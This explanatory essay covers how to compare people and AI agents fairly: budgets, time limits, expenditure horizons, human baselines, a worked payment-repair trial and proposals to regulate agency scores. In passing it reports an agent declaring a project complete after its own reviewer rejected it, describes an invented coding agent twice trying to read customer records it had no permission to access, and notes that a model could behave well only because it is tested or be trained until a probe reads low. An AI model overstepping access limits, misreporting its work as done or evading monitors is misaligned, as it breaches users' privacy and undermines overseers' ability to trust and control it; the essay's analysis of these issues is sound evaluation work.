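In a note on measuring AI ability, METR (2026) says that both the person and the AI system should know their budget and the scoring rule, since people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. The budget should include enough money for everything the work needs, including experiments.

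The conditions for the person and the AI system can be equal without being identical. For example, an engineer needs a screen and a coding agent doesn't, but both need the same error message.

An experimenter can run an AI agent on the same task six times, clearing its memory each time, but a person remembers the task. Repeating the human side of an experiment therefore requires more people, whose abilities differ.

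### How the budget changes the winner

Whether AI agents beat people at the long web searches in *VeriWeb* (2025) depends mainly on the time limit. The paper treats human performance without a limit as close to 100 per cent, which is true almost by definition because human experts wrote the answers that count as correct, typically working for an hour or two at a time. When five other people had only 12 minutes per task, about as long as AI agents usually take, they completed 47 per cent of the easiest tasks and 1 per cent of the hardest.

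The time limit can also change which of two AI systems scores higher. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific programming, OpenAI's Astra had completed 49.6 per cent of tasks after ten minutes, compared with 25.9 per cent for Anthropic's Fable. Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished the hour with 67.1 per cent to Astra's 63.1. Fable also cost more than twice as much per task. These figures come from recordings of one-hour runs, and an agent told it had only ten minutes might have worked differently.

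*AutoDataBench* (2026) gave the model Kimi K3 either 45 minutes or three hours to write training tasks for other AI systems. With the longer limit, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and it did best on a different kind of task. A profile measured under one time limit may therefore have a different shape under another.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single budget by measuring performance across a range of them. In a study of AI research, METR (2026) defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the amount of money at which people and the agent make the same progress. Below that amount the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. In symbols, if s_A(x) and s_H(x) are what the agent and a person achieve by spending x, the horizon is

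> the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. An agent that found a 1 per cent improvement for $500 and then made no further progress would have an expenditure horizon of $2,500, because a person could make the same improvement for that amount. It would save its owner $2,000 compared with paying a person.

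METR started six agents from a record set in March 2026 and estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but their progress then slowed. The human side of the comparison is weaker because METR estimated the human curve instead of paying people to compete under the same conditions.

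In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR gives a reason why such curves cross. He finds that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Once an agent has done what it can, extra money therefore buys less from it than from a person.

Costs need care even when both sides finish the task. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. On the tasks that people and agents both completed, the agents took 88 per cent less time. But the cost per attempt isn't the cost per success. If an agent succeeded half the time and someone had to spend $5 checking each attempt, a successful result would cost

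> ($2.39 + $5) / 0.5 = $14.78

which is still cheaper than the person, but by much less. (The success rate and the checking cost are invented.)

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that AI systems could become more capable and less competitive with people at the same time. This could happen if developers' yearly spending on each task grows faster than the length of task that agents can complete.

A person and an AI system may also use different shares of equal budgets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. An experimenter studying what an agent will do unsupervised should count that early finish as part of the result. An experimenter studying what the agent can do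 may tell it to continue, but should then say the same to any person who stops early.

### Experts and models with the same equipment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) matched the conditions for people and AI models unusually closely. Both chose experiments in AI research, for example to find better training data. In each of eight tasks, a person or a model described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them on a single H100, a chip for training AI. The agent wasn't told whether a person or a model had described the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on the chip and 120 hours in total.

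The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand, and they couldn't use AI to design or interpret the experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the chip time that a model and the best expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

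Multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, which the average doesn't show. For example, a model with a multiplier of 10 on one task and 0.5 on another has an average of about 2.2 by Jaffe and Sherburn's method (the geometric mean), even though its chip time on the second task is twice the expert's time.

The people still had some advantages. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check its results.

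Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when forced to think for longer between experiments, but this cost 53 per cent more and the gain could be due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never did the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so this doesn't show that they would have beaten the model under those conditions.

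The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, has doubled every 14.6 months.

These results look much better for AI than METR's. The models are newer, but the tasks also differ. NanoGPT contestants had already found many of the easy improvements, whereas everyone in the later experiment started on a new problem.

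### Which person, and how many copies?

In the persuasion experiments, AI models moved opinions 2.7 times as far as randomly chosen online workers did, but only about 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did. The right comparison group depends on the question. A charity that wants to replace its canvassers should compare the AI with them, but testing a claim that an AI system is better than any human requires a comparison with the best humans available.

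Taking the best of several people raises the standard further. Jaffe and Sherburn had an average of three experts per task and used the best attempt. The best of three people chosen at random from a group is, on average, at the group's 75th percentile. The models' scores were averages over six attempts, so their typical performance beat that of better-than-typical experts, which makes the win more impressive.

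The opposite mistake is to report an agent's best attempt against a person's only one. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

> 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This is a fair result for work in which a program can recognise a correct answer, because the user can discard the failures. If nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, an attempt chosen at random will be correct only 30 per cent of the time. Attempts by the same model also aren't independent. Ten copies of GPT-5 would probably have failed the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

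People rarely work alone, so the fairest human comparison is often a team. The AI side can be a team as well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared a single agent with an organisation in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight others. Given equal time on research questions, the organisation did worse than the single agent with three minutes, probably because it spent them planning and hiring, but better with five, ten or twenty. However, eight agents working for ten minutes use more computing than one agent working for the same time.

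Thousands of copies of an AI system help most when the work divides into separate pieces. They could repair thousands of unrelated programs at once, but they couldn't restore one payment service a thousand times faster than one copy could. A comparison should use as many copies as the budget would buy in practice. Comparing one copy with one person is still useful for learning how capable each is, but not for predicting what a company could do with a large computing budget.

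The comparison can also include a person working with an AI agent, as many engineers now do. METR suggests measuring this pair in the same way as a person or an AI system alone. We can't assume the pair will perform best, because some experiments have found that people did worse with AI help than without it.

### How good are the human baselines?

A human baseline is the result that people achieved on a test, used for comparison with an AI system's score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had. Given the results with a 12-minute limit in *VeriWeb*, the other 48 baselines are hard to interpret.

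*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- which resources they could use
- how their test differed from the AI system's
- if there was no human baseline, why not

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three leading developers against this standard and found that they included many details only sometimes and a few not at all. The reports date from spring 2025, so practice may have changed.

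Even a well-documented human baseline can be the wrong comparison. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of a METR talk, the people whose working times underlie METR's time horizons are relevant experts but have little context. An engineer who has maintained the same payment service for five years may fix a fault in ten minutes, while an equally skilled engineer who is new to the service needs three hours. An agent that matches the newcomer is still much less capable at this task than the engineer who knows the service.

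Good baselines are scarce partly because they are expensive. At about $9,000 per attempt, testing 24 experts costs more than $200,000, and a new model may make the comparison outdated within months.

### The engineer and the coding agent

Suppose a company wants to know who should repair its payment software at night, a software engineer or a coding agent. It could apply the procedure like this:

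| Condition | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Frame | The engineer with her computer; the agent with its model, harness, tools and saved notes; one night |
| Goal | The service takes payments again, and a reviewer accepts the repair |
| Activity | Repairing 20 past faults, each put back into a copy of the software |
| Actions | Any command on the copy, but no access to customer records |
| Time and money | Eight hours and £500 for each side, including the cost of checking |
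| Tools and help | The same web access; a colleague answers questions about ten of the faults |
| Measurement | Hidden tests, then two reviewers who don't know who made each repair |

The company also makes sure that neither side has seen the original repairs. Here are some invented results:

| Result | Engineer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs without help, out of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Repairs with a colleague to ask, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
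| Attempts to read customer records | 0 | 2 |
| Cost | £420 | £90 |

Overall, the agent made 15 repairs and the engineer made 9. Most of the gap comes from the faults that each had to repair alone, so the agent's advantage is small if a colleague is always on call. The company has also learned that the engineer is good at getting what she needs from other people, which the totals alone don't show.

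The sample is also small. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0 to 12 repairs for the agent's lead across 20 faults. The trial involved only one engineer, so it provides even less evidence about engineers in general.

Neither side did better on every measure, because the agent repaired more for less money but twice tried to open records that it had no permission to read. The company could give those attempts a weight, but it would have to decide how many repairs make up for one breach of customers' privacy. A firm limit makes more sense. The company could remove the agent's access to the records, confirm that it is gone, and run the trial again, since the agent may have been relying on information in them.

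If the agent still did as well, the company could say that the agent has more agency than this engineer toward restoring the payment service when each works alone for a night with these tools. That would be a good reason to use the agent at night, but not to let it redesign the software or to think that it could do the rest of her job.

### Should regulators use an agency score?

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want governments to measure and limit the agency of AI systems directly. They propose three dimensions:

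- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to another
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking
- goal persistence, or how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail

They would measure these with probes, which read a model's internal activity, and control them with "agency sliders", which an operator would set between −1 and 1. A probe would estimate the model's current level, and a controller would adjust the model's internal activity until the estimate matched the setting. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

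The best argument for this approach is that a model may behave well because it is being tested, and Boddy and Joseph expect internal activity to be harder to fake than behaviour. The sliders would also let a hospital and a research laboratory use the same model at different settings.

Boddy and Joseph accept that the method still needs testing. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, changing a model's internal activity at one layer had no effect on its behaviour, which gives some reason for doubt. Developers might also train a model, deliberately or not, until the probe gave a low reading while the behaviour stayed the same.

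A more basic problem is that the probes examine only the model, not its tools and permissions, so an agent that can only draft emails could score the same as one that can make payments. Boddy and Joseph deliberately leave out intelligence, so a clumsy agent could also score the same as a brilliant one.

A ceiling on agency has been compared to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, but agency has no standard unit comparable to a gram of plutonium. A single ceiling would need weights for the three dimensions, and those weights would determine which companies' products were legal.

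Insurance is a more promising use. An insurer only needs to know whether a score helps to predict claims, not what agency is, and it can choose the weights that predict them best. Car insurers use drivers' ages in this way. But finding those weights would take years of claims data, and the systems would keep changing in the meantime.

Regulators can also use a profile without combining its dimensions into a single score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each dimension to a different kind of rule. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, more efficacy for stronger safety measures, and more complex goals for better ways to check the system's goals. Generality affects whether one industry's regulator can handle the system or several must. Each rule needs only a threshold on one dimension, so regulators don't have to decide how much autonomy equals how much efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add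 that a profile can change whenever a developer adds a tool, so regulators would have to repeat the assessment.

Governments already assess people in much this way, one activity at a time. A driving licence, for example, covers only driving and requires a driving test, which doesn't measure how much agency the driver has in the rest of her life.
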